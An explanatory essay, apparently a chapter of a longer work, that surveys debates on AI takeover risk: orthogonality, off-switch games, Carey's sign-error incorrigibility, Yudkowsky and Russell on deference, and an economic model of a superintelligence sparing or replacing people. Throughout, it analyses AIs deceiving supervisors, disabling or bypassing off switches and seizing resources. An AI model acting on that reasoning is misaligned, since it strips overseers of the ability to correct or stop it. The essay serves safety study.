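Kaj Sotala had argued for MIRI's position and at first didn't see Loosemore's point. He changed his mind after long discussions on Facebook, and in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* he agrees that the dopamine drip is very unlikely. Programmers would first train such a machine on easier tasks, such as putting a red block on a green one, turning off the lights, writing a sonnet, and explaining why "a spring day" wouldn't fit the first line. These tasks require some sense of what the programmers want. A machine that ignored enough context to arrive at the drip would have failed long before, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

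Sotala thinks MIRI's writers conflated two claims. The Indifference Thesis is that an AI can harm people without hating them, simply by not caring about something they need, as builders pave over an ant nest. He expects almost everyone to accept this. The Difficulty Thesis is that getting an AI to care about human values in the right way is very hard, even for people who try. Sotala says stories like the Maverick Nanny illustrate the Indifference Thesis but don't support the Difficulty Thesis, because nobody can build a sentence such as "maximize human happiness" directly into a machine.

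Like Yudkowsky, he once thought that leaving out even one human value might be disastrous. He became less confident after learning programs turned out to pick up much of the world's complexity as a side effect of simple language tasks. He now defends only the weaker claim that human values are harder to learn and adopt than most other concepts.

Part of his reason is a conversation with someone who had strong psychopathic traits. Until a rather late age, this person thought people who were hurt cried deliberately, to get sympathy. The person realized this was wrong only when a romantic partner was crying in their arms. Before that, the person had been socially successful, and even charming, with a badly wrong theory of other people.

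This anecdote counts against Loosemore, because someone can pass years of social tests without sharing the feelings that the tests seem to be about. It also weakens the hope that a machine would need a deep understanding of people before it could manipulate them.

Sotala adds that some people may behave decently only because others would punish them if they didn't. An AI could learn that honesty benefits it while people supervise it, and stop being honest once they no longer can. Having different needs might also lead it to different values. Many people sympathize with animals but enjoy eating meat, which slows the spread of animal rights. A machine that doesn't eat could start from the same sympathies and soon decide that a cow's life is worth as much as a person's.

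Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, is more hopeful. He thinks that if people consistently teach an AI human values while it grows from below human level to human level, and it has little computing power to spare, it will very probably come to act on those values. His argument applies mainly to the period when people can still correct the AI, and less to what happens to its values once it is far more capable than its teachers. Sotala concluded that safe AI was a very difficult technical problem, but one that some of humanity's brightest minds could probably solve if they were careful.

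### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for expecting a takeover is inconsistent. They reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true by itself, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each.

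In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. In the premise about losing control, it has to mean general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. A program that only picks good chess moves is harmless, and to become dangerous it would have to take into account things outside the game, such as its power supply and the person who can cut it off. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

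But people who can do this can also ask whether their goals are worth having. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that winning isn't the point. So an AI with only instrumental intelligence stays inside its task and can't take over, while one with general intelligence can question its goal, and the orthogonality thesis no longer obviously applies to it.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who fear a takeover expect it to realize that it can't win while switched off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They don't expect it to conclude that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it's arbitrary to expect the first two conclusions but not the last two.

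Häggström (2021) replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He points out that considering a thought is different from accepting it. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence makes it less likely to believe that it is. It can also consider whether breaking a promise is worse than keeping one, other things being equal. If "worse" means winning fewer games, the answer is no, and the superintelligence rejects the idea because it understands it.

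Häggström then imagines a paperclip-making AI considering whether to care about ecosystems instead. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it judges the change by its present goal, so it normally sticks to paperclips. He allows for exceptions, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine switches and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine would then rewrite its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

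So the line isn't arbitrary, because a thought changes the program's plans if it bears on winning at Go. However, Häggström assumes a machine with a single fixed goal, and he admits that this makes part of his reply circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above paperclips, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a pure paperclip maximizer.

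People can revise their goals because they have several. Someone may leave a well-paid job because they never see their children, judging one thing they care about by another. Häggström suggests that human flexibility about goals may come from confusion about what we want, and compares the paperclip machine's dedication to that of a heroin addict who robs his mother. A system with mixed concerns could reflect in the way Müller and Cannon describe. Language models learn from the writing of people who have mixed concerns, so they may resemble us in this respect more than they resemble AlphaGo. But where that reflection led would depend on the concerns the system began with, and it might not lead to restraint, since people also reason their way out of promises.

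The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a simpler reply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). He takes the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of skill in moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in acting on them.

Müller and Cannon had considered this reply and thought it needed its own defence. They doubted that moral insight is possible without moral motivation, and asked whether an AI without any motivation would be dangerous. But the paperclip machine is strongly motivated to make paperclips. They also accepted that highly capable instrumental AI could do great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. That concession considerably weakens their argument, because a machine that could plan a catastrophe would already be reasoning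 about much more than a Go board.

Their criticism works better against people who treat the orthogonality thesis as a forecast, a mistake that *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also criticizes. Häggström's paperclip machine doesn't show that bad goals are likely.

### Goods that don't fit on one scale

Some people think a machine would never understand human values, because those values are open-ended. Chang (2021), a philosopher at Oxford, makes this idea precise in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, arguing that values are not quantities like length or weight. The pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding a newborn child don't differ by some number of points. Two options can also be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. And people create some of their values by choosing, as when one person gives up fancy meals to be an artist and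 another accepts dull work for a big house and garden.

A small improvement shows the difference between being on a par and being equal. Suppose a woman can't decide between a career in law and one in music. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the lawyer would settle the matter, and it usually doesn't. No single score *u* can represent this. If the careers count as tied both before and after the raise, then

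u(law) = u(music) and u(law + $500) = u(music),

so the law job must have the same score with the raise as without it. But the same job with more money is plainly better.

This is a problem for a machine that ranks everything by one number, as standard reinforcement learning does, but not for computers in general. A program could score pay and satisfaction separately, and rank one job above another only if it wins under every reasonable weighting. Suppose law gets 8 for pay and 3 for satisfaction, music gets 3 and 8, and pay may count for anywhere between 40 and 60 percent of the total. Music wins by 6 to 5 at 40 percent, and law wins by 6 to 5 at 60 percent, so the program ranks neither higher. If a raise lifts law's pay score to 8.5, each job still wins at one end of the range. But the law job with the raise beats the law job without it under every weighting, as it should.

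Incommensurable values are therefore an obstacle to one common way of building a machine that shares our values, but they don't prevent a machine from modelling those values.

Values that people create by choosing are harder for a machine to learn. If the woman has no settled commitment until she decides, watching her beforehand can't reveal one. Chang makes this objection to Russell's proposal that machines learn our values from our behaviour. A machine could still predict what the woman will choose, much as her sister might. It could also recognize that the choice is hers and leave it to her, but only if it cares whose choice it is.

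Chang herself doesn't expect incommensurable values to make a machine hesitate. She worries that machines will make our decisions by alien standards and could end up taking over. Seizing power also requires much less knowledge of human values than governing well does. For example, a blackmailer can succeed by knowing what the victim fears, without understanding what makes a life good.

Developers may also be able to make an AI reasonably safe without first solving Chang's problem. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the goal should be AI that follows instructions safely, and that this depends most on the AI's motives to reject "rogue" options. For example, an AI could refuse to disable its own monitoring without having any opinion about law and music.

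### What a test of moral judgement can measure

Developers can at least test whether a model understands moral cases. For example, they could give it a hundred short stories, such as one about a nurse who finds that a colleague has been falsifying records, ask what the person in each story should do, and count how often its answers match those of a panel of people.

Suppose one model cares about doing right and another is merely good at predicting what people approve of, and both would agree with the panel 95 times out of 100. A score of 95 then gives the testers no reason to think they have the model that cares. A score of 50 would be more informative, because a model that can't recognize wrongdoing can't reliably avoid it. So a test like this can reveal that a model doesn't understand right and wrong, but it can't show that a model with that understanding will act on it.

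The panel's answers are also most useful where people largely agree, because hard choices like the one between law and music have no agreed answer to compare the model's with. And the model is judging a nurse, so the test doesn't show what it would do if it were falsifying the records itself and stood to gain from it.

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems that perform better will also be safer and more moral. High scores on moral questions could easily encourage this assumption, because we often take good moral judgement in people as a sign of good character. But that sign is unreliable even in people, and a company can train a model specifically to give answers that users like.

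### Does intelligence bring goodness?

A few writers deny that a mind could understand what is good without caring about it. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an online essay, argues that recognizing value is part of intelligence, so a machine able to keep improving itself couldn't keep a destructive goal. One of its examples is the hexagon, which divides a flat surface into equal cells with the least possible wall. Bees, engineers and computer programs all use it. The essay predicts that a superintelligence would similarly recognize the value of humanity and therefore preserve it.

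The geometry is correct, but hexagons are efficient for almost any purpose. They save wax for bees that store honey, and they would save steel for a machine that stores paperclips. The essay's argument extends to human beings only with the further assumption that complex systems are valuable in themselves. But a machine could know exactly how complex a rainforest is without valuing that complexity more than the timber.

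Philosophers have a more careful argument for the same conclusion. Häggström says it requires three claims to be true: objective moral truths exist (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (cognitivism), and anyone who knows them is moved to act on them (internalism). He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it holds.

None of these views is eccentric. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

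He also argues that internalism wouldn't help even if it were true. A professor of moral philosophy might always give the right answer about what people ought to do, yet feel no pull to do it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor is only using moral words, not making genuine moral judgements. By the same reasoning, a machine that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips would not have sincerely judged that killing is wrong, but it would be just as dangerous.

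Even a superintelligence moved by moral insight might not be kind to us. Bostrom argued that if morality consisted entirely in maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from that arrangement. He suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximize pleasure. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that view.

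A more modest claim is that intelligence makes goodness likely but doesn't guarantee it. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. But those scientists were people with families, friends and ordinary sympathies, so intelligence may have helped them act on concerns they already had. The observation doesn't show that intelligence would give such concerns to a machine that lacked them.

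The philosopher Peter Railton has a better argument for the modest claim. He thinks learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, and he cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, it might be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general ability to solve problems. Dung answers that responding to moral features isn't the same as wanting to do what is right.

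Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers can train a system to become very good at earning almost any reward they choose. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because it collected points, although it made no sense as a way to play, and becoming more skilled did not give them a better goal. Dung leaves open whether just any reward could be used to train the much wider abilities of a superintelligence. If only certain rewards can, the range of goals a superintelligence could end up with would be narrower, but it might still not include caring about people.

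## The off-switch game and the machine that is unsure what people want

A machine can understand what people value and still not care. Stuart Russell, who came up with the coffee robot, proposes building a machine that cares only about what people want but isn't sure what that is. His 2016 Scientific American article gave three principles for its design. The machine's only purpose is to realize human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them by observing the choices people make. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell explains that he doesn't simply write the values down because people can't necessarily articulate them, so the machine has to respond to them "whatever they are".

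Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his view that this uncertainty, and the need to seek guidance from people, will keep AI systems safe. Unlike the other versions of the uncertainty claim, this one has a proof.

### The game and its payoffs

The proof is in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper Russell wrote with three colleagues. It describes a robot that is considering a single action. The action is worth some amount *U* to a person, who knows whether it would help or harm her. The robot doesn't know, but it assigns a probability to each possible value of *U*. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. If the robot ends up off, the outcome is worth 0 to her.

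| Robot's choice | Person would allow the action | Person would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The robot's goal is to make the person's payoff as high as possible. Suppose she always judges correctly. She allows the action when *U* is positive and presses the switch when *U* is negative, so waiting produces either *U* or 0, whichever is larger. Its expected value is therefore E[max(*U*, 0)]. The larger of the two numbers is never below *U*, so waiting can't be worth less than acting, and it is never below 0, so waiting can't be worth less than switching off:

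E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

If the robot thinks the action might help but might also harm, waiting is strictly better than either alternative, even when the robot is very confident that the action would help.

For example, a household robot might find a box of old papers in the attic. There is a 70 percent chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to the owner, and a 30 percent chance that they include letters she treasures, in which case it is worth −20. Throwing the papers out without asking is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the owner to decide, she lets it throw out the rubbish but stops it from throwing out the letters, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

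Waiting helps only because the owner's decision depends on what is in the box. If she decided whether to press the switch based on a coin toss, waiting would be worth half of 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The coffee robot is in that position because it treats its owner as a 20 percent hazard, like a power cut. Russell's robot treats a person reaching for the switch as evidence that its plan is bad.

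### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whatever is in the box. She lets the robot throw out rubbish with probability 1 − *e* and letters with probability *e*, so waiting is worth 7(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*. This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the robot should consult her even if her judgement is only slightly better than a coin toss.

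The result changes when the robot is more certain. Suppose the box looks like old newspapers, and the robot puts the chance of rubbish at 99 percent. Acting is now worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7, and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so waiting is better only if *e* is below about 0.02. If the owner is wrong one time in ten, the robot should ask her about the papers, where waiting yields 5.7 and acting 1, but not about the newspapers, where waiting yields 8.9 and acting 9.7. If the robot were 99.9 percent sure, she would have to be wrong less than about one time in 500 for waiting to be better. The game also assigns no penalty to asking. Even an owner who is never wrong improves the newspaper decision by only 0.2, so the robot wouldn't ask if interrupting her carried a larger penalty than that.

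Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot shouldn't always defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the child shouldn't have an off switch. They also use a more favourable model of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The owner might wrongly keep rubbish 12 percent of the time but wrongly discard her letters only 2 percent of the time. Waiting with the papers is then worth 7 × 0.88 − 6 × 0.02, or about 6. Waiting with the newspapers is worth about 8.7, which is still less than acting.

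Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot serves people best when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct. A designer could try to keep the robot hesitant by making it doubt everything, but the extra doubt would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

### What the robot has to want

In these calculations the robot's payoff is always the owner's payoff, and the result depends on this. Suppose instead that the robot's goal is to empty shelves, and it scores 10 for clearing this one whatever is in the box. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the owner would let it. Its expected score is 10 if it acts and 7 if it waits, so it acts. It is just as unsure about the letters as Russell's robot, but the letters don't affect its score. It might still wait if the owner could punish it afterwards,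 but it would be waiting to avoid failing at its goal, not because it was unsure what she values.

Getting a machine to want what people want, as the uncertainty claim requires, is most of the alignment problem.

Even if a machine wants what we want, its knowledge of our wishes would do more to prevent a takeover than its ignorance of them. Suppose such a machine considers seizing control of the world's governments for people's own good. It estimates a 1 percent chance that people would truly benefit, valued at +10, and a 99 percent chance that they would be worse off, valued at −20. The expected value of acting is 0.1 − 19.8 = −19.7, so it leaves the governments alone. It can reject the plan because it has a fairly good idea of what people want. If it waits for permission, and people give the wrong answer with probability *e*, the expected value is 0.1 − 19.9*e*. This is negative when *e*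 is more than about 0.5 percent, and in that case the machine wouldn't even suggest the plan.

Doubt matters more when the machine has misjudged people. If it were mistakenly 99 percent sure people would benefit, its calculation would be the same as for the newspapers. It would ask them first only if it believed they were almost never wrong about such things.

### A mistake in the goal itself

A robot can be unsure about what its designers left open and still be wrong about what they fixed. In Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a report supported by MIRI, the error is a single wrong sign. ("CIRL", or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to satisfy preferences that only the person knows.)

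In Carey's game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble. Half the time the gamble is worth 2 and half the time it is worth −50, and only the person knows which. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers typed a plus where they needed a minus, so that the robot scores the −50 outcome as +54. A robot with this error expects either 2 or 54 from the gamble. Both are better than the safe action or shutting down, so nothing the person tells it about the situation gives it a reason to stop. The error leads to the −50 outcome in 5 percent of games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The most anyone can gain is 2, so the game has a negative value however the person plays.

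An off switch helps only if it forces the robot to stop. With such a switch, the person can tell the robot to take the safe action, and shut it down if it gambles instead, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Even the forced switch fails if the robot can reach its goal without anyone getting a chance to press it. Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward works on the faulty robot, but a sound one also shuts down to collect it and does nothing useful. A reward that exactly matches what the robot would have gained by carrying on makes it indifferent to shutting down. But then any small benefit from avoiding the switch, such as finding another use for its parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

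Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". They apply only if the robot has the right set of possible goals and the right starting beliefs, and people need an off switch most when the designers got one of these wrong. He would rather depend on one small component that engineers have checked thoroughly. Carey invented the 10 percent chance of a sign error, and testing might catch a bug that simple. But any error that the robot's uncertainty doesn't cover would have the same effect, and subtler ones would be harder to find.

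### A machine that has learned all it can

Yudkowsky objects that even a machine that starts out deferential has a reason to stop deferring. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this with a machine that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. (CHAI is Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.) The machine starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch. The machine concludes that people don't want blue paperclips.

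Suppose that giving people exactly what they want is worth 100. The machine can't tell which of the other two theories is right, so making red paperclips and making yellow staples are each worth 50 on average. If it lets the programmer turn it off, people will pursue what they want by themselves. They may do this clumsily, but if the result is worth 60, the machine does better by stopping. With thousands of theories left, guessing would be worth almost nothing, so stopping would be better even if people did only slightly better than that.

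The machine can also resist shutdown, find out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and then produce them for nearly 100. Nobody in the story wanted office supplies, but the machine never considered that possibility, so no amount of observation will lead it to that conclusion. Because it can foresee that it will know more later, it has a reason to protect itself now.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from what she does with the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. In the attic example, waiting is worth 5.7 if the owner is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the robot could read her diary to learn what she wanted and be wrong only 2 percent of the time, acting on the diary would be worth 6.74.

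Russell answered Yudkowsky in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published alongside the explanation. He said a machine could be certain of a terrible goal only if somebody had given every better goal a starting probability of zero. A machine with sensible starting beliefs would converge gradually, and in the meantime it would act cautiously and ask permission. Continuing to observe is also an action, so unless the machine knew that observing was harmless, it would have to propose that too and let people decide.

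Yudkowsky replied that the machine would stop asking, even while still uncertain, once it no longer expected to find evidence worth the trouble. It would then do whatever is best on average given its remaining doubts. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write to leave this average far from what they value.

Russell thought a small error would be tolerable. If the machine's final goal gave people 99.9 percent of what the perfect goal would have given them, they would probably still be far better off than without its help. That is true, but it shows that small errors are tolerable only if a small mistake in the goal leads to a small loss. Yudkowsky thinks a small mistake could lead to a total loss, as in his earlier example of a future without boredom.

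They also disagreed about how much Russell's method achieves. Critics say it only moves the problem, because designers who can't write down human values now have to write down a rule for learning them. Russell replied that this is still progress, just as writing an algorithm to find the square root of a trillion-digit number is progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule is probably much simpler than a full list of human values, but said that nobody has one, and that if somebody did, the finished machine would do what people want without letting them switch it off.

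Astral Codex Ten did not take a side and suggested that the dispute depends on whether the machine could form a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell has a good case that this wouldn't happen if the correct model is among those the machine considers and it interprets the evidence properly. But people would then be safe because the machine had learned the right values, and it would hesitate only until it had learned them.

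A practical obstacle, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that the training of today's systems has no natural place to insert uncertainty about human values. Russell replied that this applies only to deep learning, which future systems may combine with parts that people program directly, as the game-playing program AlphaZero combined it with conventional search. A language model that asks before deleting a file may have learned only that users like being asked, and may not consider how much the file matters to anyone.

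### Signals that mislead

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) grants that a machine could reason as the game requires and asks whether it would then always defer. He adapts an example from Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice says yes, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

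Neth then makes Rob more confident, with values from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40, and asking is worth slightly more, at 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Rob gets the wrong answer from Alice with probability *ε*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*, so Rob books without asking once *ε* is above about 1.2 percent. The answer might be wrong because the line is bad, or because Alice is lying to Rob or to herself. Making Rob ignore these possibilities would leave him with a poor understanding of people, and he would be bad at any job that requires understanding them.

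Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared waiting to getting free information, which a theorem says never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Neth shows that deferring to someone's answer can be worth less than hearing it and then deciding. With a 2 percent error rate, deferring to Alice is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says.

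A machine might also avoid the information. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows such a theory may turn down free evidence because it could be misleading. Designers might want a machine to be cautious in this way. Even an agent that simply maximizes expected utility can have reason to refuse evidence if it isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine could only approximate it.

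One of Neth's referees objected that Rob is right to ignore an answer he has good reason to distrust. Neth agrees, provided that Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If Rob's deference depends on his initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. In another of Russell's examples, where the stakes are much higher than a hotel bill, a plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that was confident enough that people would accept this might not ask them.

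Neth's figures don't show that such failures would be common, and he acknowledges that a machine might defer in nearly every case that matters. But he argues that one exception could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common for the exceptions to be negligible.

### When the robot and the person see different things

Russell's centre has kept working on the model. CHAI (2022) lists extensions to partial obedience and to people who are unsure of their own preferences. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* includes more recent work on training language-model agents. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows.

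In their example, someone wants to delete files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether it has legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits for approval, the person can't tell whether it has legacy or modern code. With version 1.0 she expects −1 on average and stops it, and with version 2.0 she expects +2 and lets it run. Their average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She can then safely approve version 2.0 and refuse version 1.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So the robot sometimes bypasses the switch even though the person is rational and she and the robot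 want the same thing.

Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the robot always waits when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, under the best plan the robot runs one type of code without asking. The two of them earn more, but she has less control. Letting the robot send one more kind of message can also change it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

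If the robot can tell the person everything it has observed, it never loses anything by leaving the decision to her. If it already knows everything she knows, including what she wants, it never needs to wait for her. A superintelligence that had studied people for long enough might come close to knowing that much. In the model this does no harm, because the robot and the person share the same payoffs, but a machine with Carey's sign error would not wait either.

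## An economic model in which a superintelligence gains by sparing people

Russell's robot spares people because it shares their goals. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) instead considers a machine that gives human welfare no weight. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues that even this machine would often do better by leaving people alive and productive. Economists have long studied why kings and bandits, who have usually been stronger than farmers, don't take everything from them.

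The AI in Thompson's model makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson begins with a government that can punish theft. The AI would most like to steal and get away with it, but it prefers trading to being punished, so it trades if it expects punishment. People will punish it only if doing so harms them less than letting the theft go. A threat to cut off a whole country's electricity over a truckload of zinc, for example, isn't credible.

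A superintelligence could probably ignore any government, so Thompson takes this protection away and looks for others.

### Fleeing, taxes and payment in advance

In the first setting without government protection, several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and people can move part of their zinc production from one to another. The local AI can steal everything or "skim", taking little enough that people stay. Let *S* be what it gets in the year it steals everything, *s* what it gets each year after people have left, and *T* what it gets each year by skimming, with *S* > *T* > *s*. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, is how much next year's income counts compared with this year's. Skimming forever is worth *T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* + …, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *δ*). The AI therefore skims if

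T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), or δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The AI therefore takes a little at a time if it is patient, and seizes what people have if it is not. People also need somewhere better to go, so Thompson assumes a rival that takes less, perhaps because it has little use for zinc.

In the second setting, one AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. It still has a reason to leave people some of what they produce, because people who lose everything have no incentive to keep mining. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why some autocrats tax their subjects moderately. The inequality is the same, except that *T* is now the yearly tax and *s* is what the AI can take each year from people who have given up.

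In an invented example, seizing everything yields 100 once, while taxing yields 30 a year. Taxing forever is worth 30/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 100 if *δ* is above 0.7. Taxing is worth 300 when *δ* is 0.9, but only 75 when it is 0.6.

Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI that could live forever might still expect to lose its territory. If there is a 40 percent chance each year that a rival will take over, income next year is worth at most 60 percent as much as the same income now, and the AI in the example seizes everything immediately.

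The third setting removes the long-term stake. The AI gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have shaky claims to the same zinc. People respond by producing only what they need to live on, a tactic Thompson takes from research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Stealing is then hardly worth the trouble. The AI can ignore people and use its time elsewhere, which is worth *I*, or pay in advance for zinc worth *E* that they will produce later. With a discount factor of *β* for the delay, it pays if *βE* ≥ *I*, or

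β ≥ I/E.

If the zinc is worth 50 and ignoring people is worth 40, *β* must be at least 0.8. People keep the bargain because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

Thompson gives the AI in this setting no way to force people to work, though an AI this powerful could presumably make them mine by threatening to starve them. He discusses slavery only in connection with the single ruler. He argues that a patient slave-owner would feed and educate its slaves and give them medical care as long as that raised their output.

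According to Thompson, people's welfare gets worse from one setting to the next. His payoffs only partly agree.

| Setting | Patient AI | Impatient AI |
|---|---|---|
| People can flee | Small loss every year | Heavy loss once, then a moderate loss every year |
| One ruler, no escape | Small loss every year | Heavy loss every year |
| People withhold output | Full gains from trade | Bare subsistence, but no theft |

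People have a weaker bargaining position in the third setting, but they don't necessarily live worse. Losing the chance to flee leaves them worse off under an impatient AI. People who withhold their output from a patient AI, though, get the best payoff in the model, the same as under a government that could punish theft.

An AI that taxes all of humanity has already taken over. Thompson's second setting gives it a reason not to ruin people after taking over, which is different from a reason to leave them in charge.

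### When the land is worth more than the people

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. His model also assumes that people are worth keeping. In the invented example, the land yielded nothing after the seizure because nobody was left to work it. Suppose the AI can work the land with machines and earn 40 a year, more than the 30 it got in taxes. With *δ* at 0.9, seizing everything is now worth 100 + 360 = 460, and taxing is still worth 300. Thompson's condition becomes 60*δ* ≥ 70, which no discount factor below 1 can satisfy.

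A more patient AI now has more reason to replace people. With *δ* at 0.99, seizing is worth 4,060 and taxing is worth 3,000. Even if the machines cost 500 to build, this AI would replace people, while the less patient one would keep taxing them.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock gives a popular version of the case for sparing people in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026). He sees no reason for a superintelligence to get rid of us, because we are cheap and already work late to build data centres, power plants and chip factories for AI. But he also describes how it could get rid of us, by waiting a century while people train robots to do everything that people do now, so that it no longer needs us.

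Thompson answers this worry in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at mining zinc and still leave the mining to them, because its time is better spent on something like interstellar engineering.

Yudkowsky explains the principle of comparative advantage and its limits in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He imagines two countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes 10 hotdogs in 6 hours and 15 buns in 4. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hotdogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45. Both countries work less, even though Freedonia makes both foods faster than Sylvania.

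The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians go on existing whatever happens. It compares ways of using their labour but leaves out what else Freedonia could do with their land. Suppose a person's work is worth 5 a day to an AI, but growing that person's food takes a field on which solar panels would earn 8. The AI can use comparative advantage to choose the person's job, but it would still earn 3 more a day from the panels. Yudkowsky's own examples are horses, which could still be sent to glue factories once there were cars, and Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

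Thompson's footnote doesn't fill the gap, because comparative advantage can explain why an AI would trade with people who are there anyway, but not why it would give up resources to keep them there.

### A little sunlight

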